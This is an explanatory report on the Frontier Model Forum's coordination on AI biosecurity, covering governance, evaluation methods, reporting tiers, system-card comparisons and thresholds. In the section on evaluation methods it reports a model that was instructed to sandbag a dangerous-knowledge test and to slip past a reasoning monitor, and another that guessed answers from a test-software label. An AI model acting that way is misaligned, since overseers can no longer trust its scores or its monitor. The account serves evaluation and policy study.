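# The Frontier Model Forum and industry coordination on AI biosecurity

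## What the Frontier Model Forum is and why rival companies coordinate on biological risk

The Frontier Model Forum is a US non-profit through which six developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work together on the safety of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to *Publications*, the Forum's dated list of its documents and news. The six compete for many of the same customers with general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Through the Forum, they try to agree on how to handle a few dangers that could hurt very large numbers of people, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ("CBRN") weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

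Biological risk was an early concern for the Forum. In October 2023, The Stack, a technology news site, reported the Forum's warning that future language models without proper safeguards could speed up malicious misuse of biology within 36 months. A few weeks before that period ended in October 2026, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported work on such weapons. This is evidence of worrying use and of one company watching for it. It is much harder to establish whether a model has brought anyone closer to a weapon, and a good part of the Forum's work on biology concerns how to do that.

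### Members, control and money

The Forum has three mandates. It identifies best practices and supports the writing of standards. It advances the science of AI safety and security, partly by paying for research through the AI Safety Fund. And it helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information about safety.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's website page *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. In December 2026, a developer would have to beat every model that was in wide use in December 2025. That is not a very high bar for a large laboratory at the present pace of improvement, and the Forum says it made the definition broad to bring in more participants. Because the definition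 covers only general-purpose models, it excludes biological tools, the specialised AI software that scientists train on biological data, for example to design proteins.

A company needs more than capable models to join the Frontier Model Forum. As of 2024, the criteria in the Forum's *Membership* required an applicant to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing its models' risks, show that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a release, support outside research and testing, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

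Chris Meserole, whom the founding companies announced as executive director in October 2023, named the same six members to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*. The Forum's list of announcements runs to the end of July 2026 and shows no new member after Amazon and Meta, so six is the best available count for December 2026. Several important developers are not members, including Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Both did sign voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026 alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. No Chinese company is a member either, including DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download.

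The Forum's members control it. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues, and each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, which Siviq, a website of data on non-profits, reproduces. The six directors in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* mostly hold policy jobs at their companies, and none has a title in biology or biosecurity. Anthropic's director is its head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's runs frontier policy and public affairs, and OpenAI's heads national security policy.

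The founders had planned for more outside influence. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, a statement from the founding period, they promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds to help guide strategy. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still included the promise, but the Forum had removed it from the page by September 2026. Outside experts take part in the biology work, but company representatives make up the operating board.

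The Forum has a small budget. Its annual report puts member fees at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Those totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, from four members and then six, but this is inferred only from the totals and the Forum may set fees differently. Programmes took between 55% and 61% of spending in the two years, and administration between 35% and 42%. According to its tax return, the Forum spent $1.03 million in its first year of operations, July 2023 to June 2024, including about $402,000 on pay, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. It did not hire its first employee besides Meserole until March 2024, and the annual report gives no staff count. A budget this size pays for an office that convenes people and drafts documents, so most of the expertise and all of the models have to come from the companies.

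### The AI-Bio workstream

The Forum's programme on biological risk is its AI-Bio workstream, which runs beside others on cyber risk, the security of AI systems, company safety policies and, according to the website menu of the Frontier Model Forum (2026), nuclear risk. The remit is in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*. The companies want a shared understanding of threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how), of safety evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and of protective measures. They also want common approaches to thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company has to do more. Company staff and outside experts work on these questions in regular meetings, and the Forum turns some of the results into short public papers it calls issue briefs. Those that deal with biology are, in date order:

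- 20 December 2024: *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, on the kinds of test
- 18 March 2025: *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, on which results to publish and which to hold back
- 12 May 2025: *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, on when a model's abilities call for further assessment or stronger protection
- 30 July 2025: *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, on protective measures
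- 7 July 2026: *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which takes in biology along with other dangers
- 31 July 2026: *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, on AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves and the specialised software they can operate

Four of the six briefs have "preliminary" in the title or subtitle. No brief on biology appeared for eleven months after July 2025.

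The Forum uses "biosafety" mainly to mean protection against deliberate misuse, which can mislead readers from public health. Most specialists use "biosafety" for preventing accidents, such as an infection in a laboratory worker, and "biosecurity" for preventing theft and deliberate misuse.

Much biological knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that the same facts and methods used in medicine could also help an attacker. Someone who asks how a virus enters human cells may well be working on a vaccine. A company therefore cannot remove biology from a model without making it much less useful to scientists, and it can rarely tell from a question alone why someone is asking.

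*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other resources available, called the *baseline*. In an invented example, 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with internet search, and 16 of 100 complete it with search and a new model, so the uplift is six percentage points. If the comparison group also had last year's model and 14 of them succeeded, the uplift would fall to two points, even though the new model is just as capable. A company's choice of baseline therefore partly determines its result.

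A *safeguard*, which the Forum calls a "mitigation", is any measure meant to keep people from causing harm with a model. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and checking who users are before giving them sensitive capabilities. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises when true information spreads to people who could misuse it. For example, a paper on exactly where a model helps with a dangerous task could help someone who wants to carry out that task. The Forum also worries about "attention hazards", where publicity draws malicious people towards an idea. It publishes on AI and biology only after experts have reviewed the material. This is sensible, but it means that outsiders can judge the workstream only by what the reviewers thought safe to publish.

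### Why competitors would cooperate

Good tests are expensive to make, but once one exists, other companies can run it at little extra cost. One virology test that the AI Safety Fund supported has 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, and experts had to validate it. Without some arrangement for sharing the work, each company has a reason to wait for another to pay, or to build a private test whose results can't be compared with anyone else's.

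Each company's refusals also cover only its own models. A person whom Anthropic blocks can try another developer the same day, so each company has a stake in how careful its rivals are. This is part of the reason the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. Developers outside the Forum limit what such an agreement can achieve. Meserole described to Congress a practice called adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, at large scale and against the owner's terms. The copy gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then releases the copy openly, people can run it themselves, and no company can refuse their requests. Meserole was talking about cyberattacks, but the reasoning also applies to biology.

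Strict safeguards also have a commercial cost. They turn away some honest biologists along with the occasional dangerous one, and the honest ones can pay a competitor instead. A small example with invented numbers shows why this could push companies towards weaker protection than they would like.

In a simple model, two companies, A and B, each earn 10 from their biology customers and choose either strict or loose safeguards. If only one is loose, customers worth 4 move to it from the strict company. Each loose company also raises the chance of a disaster, which would bring lawsuits, public anger and harsh new laws for both. This added risk has an expected cost of 2 to each company if one is loose, and 4 if both are.

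| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| A is loose | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by being loose (12 instead of 10 if B is strict, and 6 instead of 4 if B is loose). B faces the same choice, so both go loose and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by both being strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

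A company gains from loosening its safeguards when the customers it wins (4) are worth more than its own share of the extra risk (2). If the customers were worth only 1, each company would stay strict without any agreement, and this reason for a forum would disappear. Much of the argument for coordination therefore depends on the factual question of how much business a company loses by keeping a biological safeguard.

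When a company does gain by loosening, a penalty can remove the incentive. With a penalty of 3, A would earn 9 by loosening against a strict rival, less than the 10 it already has. Visibility can also deter loosening, because real companies make this choice repeatedly. If B sees A loosen and responds by doing the same, A gains 2 in the first round and loses 4 in every later round. That deters A only if B finds out, which gives rivals a practical reason to want common tests and common terms for reporting the results.

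The table leaves out the public, whose losses in a disaster would be far larger than the companies'. Two firms could settle on equally weak safeguards, so coordination can stop them from undercutting each other without ensuring that the public is adequately protected. Competition law also restricts what rivals may agree on, and Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance about what they can share under antitrust and export control rules.

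### What the Forum cannot do

The Forum offers only one of those two remedies, visibility. Nothing on the public record shows that it can compel a member to do anything. Its published membership criteria contain no fines, no inspections and no procedure for expelling a company that stops meeting them. A member has to show that its reviews can delay a release, but the member decides whether to delay. Information sharing is voluntary, and the briefs are guidance. Because the members appoint the directors, any binding rule would need the consent of companies it would bind. Members may press one another in private, and the Forum may have unpublished internal rules.

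Three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are now planning a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. It would be modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, although Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, wrote that the new body would have more power to act than the Forum and might test models itself. The plan suggests that the companies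 don't think the Forum could do that job.

### Two views of the Forum

Supporters of the Forum think that coordination raises the standard of practice. In their view, common tests, a common idea of when a model is dangerous and a place to compare notes help the less careful of the six companies catch up with the more careful. If they are right, members should be adopting new tests or tightening their frameworks in response to what the Forum publishes.

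Sceptics think that the Forum mainly serves its members' reputations and helps them hold off regulation. 李 cites someone who had worked with the Forum and doubted that founding such bodies solves the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution to answer public worry. If the sceptics are right, the briefs mostly describe what members already did, at a level the least willing members could accept, and members would cite them when legislators proposed binding rules. But a company that joined for its reputation could still end up with better tests.

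The companies' conduct outside the Forum does not settle the matter. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but its members are free to lobby, and they do not always oppose regulation. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft urged Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA sales (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). A sceptic would point out that this duty would fall on DNA sellers, not on the AI companies.

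## How the companies describe biological tests and decide what to publish

Companies can compare their models' biological abilities only if they describe their tests in the same terms. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy that sorts biological tests by method and subject. Three months later, it recommended which results companies should publish and which they should hold back. Members that follow both documents still choose their own tests and passing marks.

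### Three methods

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a company can give to different models. A computer usually does the grading, so benchmarks are easy to repeat and useful for comparing models. They were the most common method when the Forum wrote the taxonomy. Of the 18 publications in its appendix, which the Forum calls non-exhaustive, 12 used benchmarks, six used red-team exercises and six used controlled studies, with some using two methods. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all had entries on the list, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

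A high score on a biological test shows that a model can answer certain kinds of questions, but not that a person using the model could do the work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored higher than every expert on the fixed knowledge tests. It also did well on longer tasks that it had to carry out itself, but SecureBio found those results less conclusive.

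Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model may refuse to answer or do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes an experiment in which researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. A low score alone therefore can't prove that a model lacks an ability. The experiment isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides abilities unprompted, because the model was following instructions.

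In a *red-team exercise*, people play the part of an attacker and change their approach as the model responds. They can discover dangers that question-writers did not think of and test how well safeguards withstand a determined user. The results depend heavily on who takes part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, includes ratings from three chemistry experts, who scored the model's help from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

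In a *controlled study*, the organisers give one group the model and another group only other resources, such as internet search, and compare what each group can do. This is the only one of the three methods that measures uplift directly. Participants may work entirely on computers or in a "wet lab", where they handle real biological materials. Anthropic ran a virology trial of this kind for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's web version of that card, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Work by participants with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures.

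Such trials take a lot of effort, and Anthropic may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier. Small trials can also miss a real effect. In the earlier invented example, with 100 novices in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point uplift runs from about −3 to +15 points. That result would be consistent with either no uplift or a large one.

### Four domains

The Forum also sorts tests by *domain*, meaning what they measure. Tests of scientific knowledge cover general biological facts, while tests of scientific reasoning cover multi-step research skills, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a graph. A model needs both knowledge and reasoning to be useful in medicine, so a high score in either is weak evidence of danger.

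Tests of hazardous biological knowledge are closer to the threat because they cover the detailed knowledge someone would need for a particular step in creating a biological weapon. This includes *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up by doing a task and rarely write down. The Forum names six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. "Amplify" includes using a model to increase an attack's effect on society without changing its physical effect.

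Testing a model on one stage of a biological attack reveals little about how much it would help with the whole attack. Suppose an attacker has to get through five stages and has an independent 50% chance at each. The chance of getting through all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance rises only to about 6%. If it raises the chance at all five to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%. A company that tests only one stage can't tell these two cases apart.

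The last domain, automated processes, covers whether a model can carry out steps itself rather than explain them. In a recent example quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete by itself, with harmless organisms as stand-ins. A simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong at a real bench. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that testing a model alone may also miss abilities that appear only when it operates biological tools.

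What each of these tests measures depends on whether a company runs it before or after adding safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls a test without safeguards a "maximal capability evaluation", which estimates the worst that the model could do, and a test with them a "safeguard evaluation". A low score on a maximal capability evaluation suggests that the model can't help an attacker, while a low score on a safeguard evaluation may mean only that the model refuses to.

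Newer tests don't fit neatly into the four domains. To judge whether GPT-6 Astra could help an expert create a new kind of threat, OpenAI asked it to predict the results of low-risk, unpublished experiments, such as how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. The task tests scientific reasoning, but OpenAI uses it as a stand-in for dangerous design work. In 2024, the Forum expected that companies would need new kinds of test, and it planned to match specific threat models to its categories to find gaps. Its list of publications, which runs to July 2026, includes no later title about a revised taxonomy or that matching exercise.

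### Testing in languages other than English

The 2024 taxonomy has no category for language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, from July 2026, addresses language and also takes a firmer position on method. In 2024, the Forum described benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies without ranking them. It now recommends that companies aim to measure uplift and base their tests on studies of people rather than on fixed questions and answers.

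A model may add little for someone who reads English, because they can already find a great deal through a search engine. It could add much more for someone whose language has few technical sources online, so the Forum wants separate search baselines for each language it tests. Local conditions also matter, because an answer that gives little help where the law restricts access to biological materials may give real help in a country without such controls.

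Translating an English test is a poor substitute for writing a new one, because translation can change the meaning and miss dangers that have no English equivalent. The Forum recommends tests written by native speakers who are also experts in the relevant weapon, but acknowledges that such people are scarce. Companies also can't rely on another AI model alone to grade the answers. The Forum cites a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. In several languages, automated grades differed substantially from those of human experts, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu.

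Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum suggests full testing for a few high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum level of safety for languages with little available data. It also wants companies to publish results by language instead of one overall score. An average can hide a serious failure in one language. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request in nine languages but only half of them in a tenth has an average refusal rate of 95%.

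The evidence for this comes mostly from outside biology. Research cited by the Forum found that safety training can be less effective in other languages, but existing multilingual tests mostly cover topics such as hate speech and child safety. It is unclear whether the failures come from the models or from the filters around them, so the Forum recommends testing each separately. The Forum published its own recommendations on disclosure 16 months before it listed standard rules on what to disclose about such tests as future work.

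### Three reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Its recommendations reflect discussions among the member companies and outside experts. An asterisk marks items that may move to another tier depending on a test's results.

- **Tier 1, the public:** the research question, the scientific domain, the general methods, the methods and results for public benchmarks, a profile of any human participants, the models tested\*, example tasks\*, the method of analysis\*, the main findings\* and the study's limitations.
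- **Tier 2, trusted networks:** the full threat model\*, the detailed methods, the detailed analysis of results\* and the ways in which testers enhanced the model\*. These networks can include government agencies, other AI developers, trusted researchers and important suppliers.
- **Tier 3, private:** specific weaknesses in a model\*, the data that made a model better at a biological test, and private test questions. Only those who need the information to act on it should see it, such as the developer or a national security agency.

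Companies should be cautious by default and share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard. Eight of the 18 items have an asterisk, and footnotes allow less detail on others. For example, a company may keep the exact branch of biology private because of a test's results, or describe the participants only in general terms.

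The Forum thinks the detailed methods of most public benchmarks can be published, but that those of controlled uplift studies should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. Outsiders therefore can't examine the controlled studies, which measure uplift most directly, as closely as they can examine benchmarks.

The experts disagreed about whether companies should publish details of *model enhancements*, also known as elicitation. These are the things testers do to get the best performance out of a model, such as training it further on relevant material or giving it software tools. Many of the experts wanted the details published, because a reader can't interpret a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried. A model that scores 20% after an hour of effort might score 50% after a month. The concern about publishing is that a description of what made a model more capable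 could help someone who wants to misuse it. There was too little agreement to put the item in Tier 1, so the Forum suggests a compromise in which companies might publish the number of hours testers spent, or general principles such as the use of tools, and keep the rest in Tier 2 or private.

### An invented test, sorted

Suppose a company writes 200 private questions about why laboratory procedures fail. Its model scores 45%, and a group of experts averages 25%. The test is a benchmark because the model answers a fixed set of questions. It measures scientific reasoning if the questions are about ordinary laboratory work, but hazardous biological knowledge if they concern a step in creating a threat. The Forum includes troubleshooting know-how in the hazardous category. If the questions concern the build stage and the company ran the test before adding safeguards, the test is a maximal capability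 evaluation of hazardous knowledge.

The test compared the model with experts who worked without it, and no novices answered with the model's help, so the model's 20-point lead doesn't measure uplift. Chance doesn't easily explain the lead, since with 200 questions the 95% confidence interval around the model's score is about 38% to 52%. Whether 25% is a fair figure for experts depends on who they were and how hard they tried.

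| Fact about the test | Tier | Could the result change this? |
|---|---|---|
| It asks whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work | 1 | Only if the question would reveal the threat model |
| It is a benchmark with 200 questions | 1 | No |
| The experts' training and experience | 1 | Yes, the company may give less detail |
| The model's name | 1 | Yes |
| One sample question, with hazardous details removed | 1 | Yes |
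| How the company graded the answers | 1 | Yes |
| The scores of 45% and 25% | 1 | Yes |
| The test can't measure uplift | 1 | No |
| Which attacker and which attack the company had in mind | 2 | Yes |
| What the pattern of right and wrong answers implies about risk | 2 | Yes |
| The tools and extra training behind the 45% | 2, disputed | Yes |
| A specific weakness in the model that the test exposed | 3 | Yes, it may become public after a fix |
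| The 200 questions and their answers | 3 | No, but the company may share them with trusted testers |

If the model scored 90% and its answers exposed a weakness that an attacker could exploit immediately, the company could withhold the model's name, the sample question, the grading method and both scores until it had fixed the problem. The public might learn only that the company had run a biology benchmark and the overall level of risk it had assigned.

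### Two system cards compared with Tier 1

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for major models two days apart in September 2026, which allows a close comparison. Both have released newer models since, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has separate sections on the "High" and "Critical" biological thresholds. This is how the biology sections of the two September cards compare with the items in Tier 1.

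| Tier 1 item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and domain | Yes | Yes |
| General methods | Yes | Yes |
| Public benchmark methods and results | Yes, for an adapted public test | No test identified as public |
| Participant profile | Yes, numbers and qualifications for the main expert comparisons | Partly, with numbers for some exercises |
| Models tested | Yes | Yes, but with a contradiction |
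| Example tasks | Tasks described, no sample question | One exercise described, no sample question |
| Method of analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Main findings | Treated as "High", below "Critical" | Treated as "CB-1", below "CB-2" |
| Limitations | Yes | Yes |

The lower labels, "High" and "CB-1", concern helping people with limited expertise to make known weapons, while the higher labels, "Critical" and "CB-2", concern help with making new weapons.

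Both companies publish most of what the Forum recommends, and sometimes more. Anthropic, for example, published the full scales its experts used to rate the model's help and the feasibility of each attack scenario. The clearest omission is a sample question, which the Forum thinks every benchmark report should include. Earlier reports had the same weakness. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests, and found that all of them were weak on examples of test material and on detailed lists of the conditions under which testers elicited the model's performance.

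Anthropic's card contradicts itself about which version of the model was tested. It first states that every test in the section was run on the final version of Claude Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, Anthropic explains that several scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Using that version was reasonable, since refusals would have lowered the scores, but someone who read only the summary would be misled.

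Neither company reports results from a new controlled study. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods but reports no comparison with a control group for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI cites earlier laboratory studies and says further studies might change its conclusion. Neither biology section breaks results down by language, which the Forum had advised only two months earlier.

Readers need the scoring rules to interpret a published test result, because the treatment of refusals can move a score across a threshold. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of 60 questions about tacit knowledge correctly, or 63.33%, which was below the 80% threshold. But the model had declined to answer many questions fully, and OpenAI counts such refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. That raised the score to 90%, or 54 of 60, which implies 16 refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions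 out, which would give 38 of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold.

The cards also show that companies can use the same test but judge the results against different baselines. Both companies used the Virology Capabilities Test, the 322-question benchmark that the AI Safety Fund supported. OpenAI compared its model with a strong expert, at about the 80th percentile, who scores 31%. Anthropic compared its model with the average expert, who scores 22.1%. The difference didn't matter in September, when Astra scored 56% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, but a model scoring 27% would have exceeded Anthropic's baseline and not OpenAI's.

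A second pair of tests has the same name but very different designs. Both companies worked with the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics on predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. OpenAI gave its model, Astra, 5,000 examples with known results and access to web search. It set the threshold at a correlation of 0.600 between predicted and real results, and Astra scored 0.528. Anthropic gave its model, Mythos 5.1, no known results for the type of virus in the test and no internet access. It used a different scoring measure, and the model only had to beat a simple use of an existing biological tool, which it did. Astra therefore missed its threshold and Mythos 5.1 met its own, but these results don't show which model is better at the task. Such differences make it hard for a regulator to compare companies, though in this case both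 had published enough for an outsider to notice them.

For its tests of biological design, Anthropic went further than the Forum's compromise on the disputed matter of enhancements. It gave the time limits, computing resources, number of attempts and the amount of text the model could process. OpenAI described the tools available in several of its advanced tests, but for its work as a whole it reported only that it had tried various methods, including different prompts and supporting software.

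OpenAI was frank about tests that had gone wrong. In one that it is now retiring, the model had to pick out the working protein designs from groups of five without being told how many each group contained. Some versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a label in the testing software that included "single_true". Publishing a mistake like this gives attackers no useful information and can keep another company from repeating it.

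### Withholding the most alarming results

A company that follows the reporting tiers will publish less about a model that looks dangerous than about one that looks safe. The Forum openly acknowledges that if a model crosses a capability threshold, testers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall level of risk. The company decides how hazardous the information is, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

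Withholding test results could distort what the public knows even if every published report is accurate. If companies run 20 tests, get five alarming results and withhold three of them, outsiders see two alarming results among 17, or 12%, when the true share is 25%. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company withheld a result to protect the public or to protect a product launch.

The argument for delaying publication is that some facts are dangerous and can't be taken back once published. A description of a weakness that a company hasn't fixed is more useful to an attacker than to an ordinary reader. The people who can fix it need to know at once, which Tier 3 allows, but the public can wait until the danger has passed. The Forum suggests publishing after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

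A recent case went much as the Forum recommends. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December. The delay in publication did the public little harm, and outsiders eventually learned what had been wrong.

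Companies sometimes publish alarming conclusions about their own models. In June 2026, Anthropic said it believed that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outsiders cannot tell from such disclosures how many other findings remain private, because findings that companies permanently withhold leave no public trace.

Information hazards are a strong reason to withhold the details of a finding, but a much weaker reason to conceal that the finding exists. The Forum's recommendations do not require a company to disclose that it has withheld a result, or to have an independent body confirm that publication would be dangerous. In most cases, a company could announce that it withheld a biological result, and name the agency that reviewed it, without helping an attacker. Anthropic already does part of this on another subject. It acknowledges that it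 removed sensitive material from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, namely measures of how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

Some of the experts the Forum consulted would accept companies sharing less about findings that a model is dangerous, but want them to share more when they claim a model is safe. The Forum uses the term "inability safety claim" for a company's claim that its model lacks a certain dangerous ability. If the claim is true, details of the test are less likely to help an attacker, because the model lacks that ability. If it is false, the company may release the model with safeguards that are too weak, so outsiders need enough information to find the mistake. Wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous is usually less harmful, since it leads mainly to unnecessary safeguards.

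By this standard, the statements in the September cards that most need checking are that GPT-6 Astra is below "Critical" and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is below "CB-2". Both companies give a fair amount of detail. OpenAI describes the data behind each of its new tests and admits that the thresholds were difficult to set. Anthropic lists the model's weaknesses that led to its conclusion, such as a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgment. MCNAIR, an outside group, has published a review of Anthropic's reasoning.

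But Anthropic considers its automated tests insufficient for this decision and relies partly on experts' findings from red-team exercises. Those experts generally used the earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic suspects that version had some of the weaknesses more severely than the released model, which modestly lowers its confidence. The public can see the experts' ratings and the scale they used, but an outsider would have to read the scenarios to check whether the ratings were right. The scenarios describe catastrophic attacks, and the Forum's tiers would rightly keep them from the public.

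## When a model counts as dangerous in biology

Labels such as "High" and "CB-1" come from the companies' frontier safety frameworks. A company assigns a label by comparing its evidence about a model with a threshold it wrote beforehand. Writing the threshold first leaves the company less room to explain away an unwelcome result.

In May 2024, all six companies that now belong to the Forum promised to write such thresholds when they and ten others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a framework stating when it would consider a severe risk intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that point. One commitment, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), was to develop a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The commitments are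 voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) describes four kinds of threshold, which differ in what a company has to measure.

A *capability threshold* is a specific ability that would pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards. The Forum's example is the ability to design a new pathogen with pandemic potential without human help.

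A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used in training. A company knows this figure before it has a finished model to test. But a model trained with more computation is not always more dangerous, and the figure does not measure what the model can do in biology.

To set an *outcome-based threshold*, a company describes a harmful scenario, such as a non-expert creating a biological weapon, and tests how much the model would help someone carry it out. It can then set several levels, such as medium, high and critical, according to how much the model contributes. Writing realistic and complete scenarios is difficult.

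A *risk threshold* is a numerical limit on risk. A hypothetical company might refuse to release any model that raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. Such a threshold is the most direct measure of what people care about, but to apply it, the company would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, and how many would succeed with and without the model. If its estimate of the number of attackers could be wrong by a factor of 100, its risk estimate could be too.

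Most companies chose capability thresholds for biology as a compromise, because a model's abilities are more closely tied to the danger than computation is and are easier to measure than risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already made this argument about AI risks in general. It also warned that a capability threshold can miss how people will use a system after its release. A model that anyone can download for free poses a different risk than the same model restricted to users who pass identity checks.

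Outcome-based thresholds, which Meta uses, include more of this context because the scenario specifies who is acting and what they are trying to do. In practice, they overlap with capability thresholds. For example, "the model can help a novice make a weapon" describes both an ability and a harm. The Forum treats its members' capability and outcome thresholds as versions of the same idea.

### The non-expert uplift threshold

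A model crosses the *non-expert uplift threshold* if, compared with other available resources, it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat. The help might be specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction, as long as it meaningfully reduces the skill, resources or time they would otherwise need.

The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a company should assess a model further or add safeguards, because crossing it doesn't mean an attack has become likely. Someone with good instructions still needs a laboratory and materials.

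The six companies define the threshold differently. The table uses Anthropic's wording from July 2026, OpenAI's from May 2026, and the other four companies' wording from the Forum's appendix, which was accurate in May 2025.

| Company | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | "Material uplift" from expert-level, interactive instruction | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
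| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability | Not stated | Cause a mass-casualty event |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed consistently | Resources currently available, according to the Forum | Complete complex chemical and biological work, including in a laboratory |
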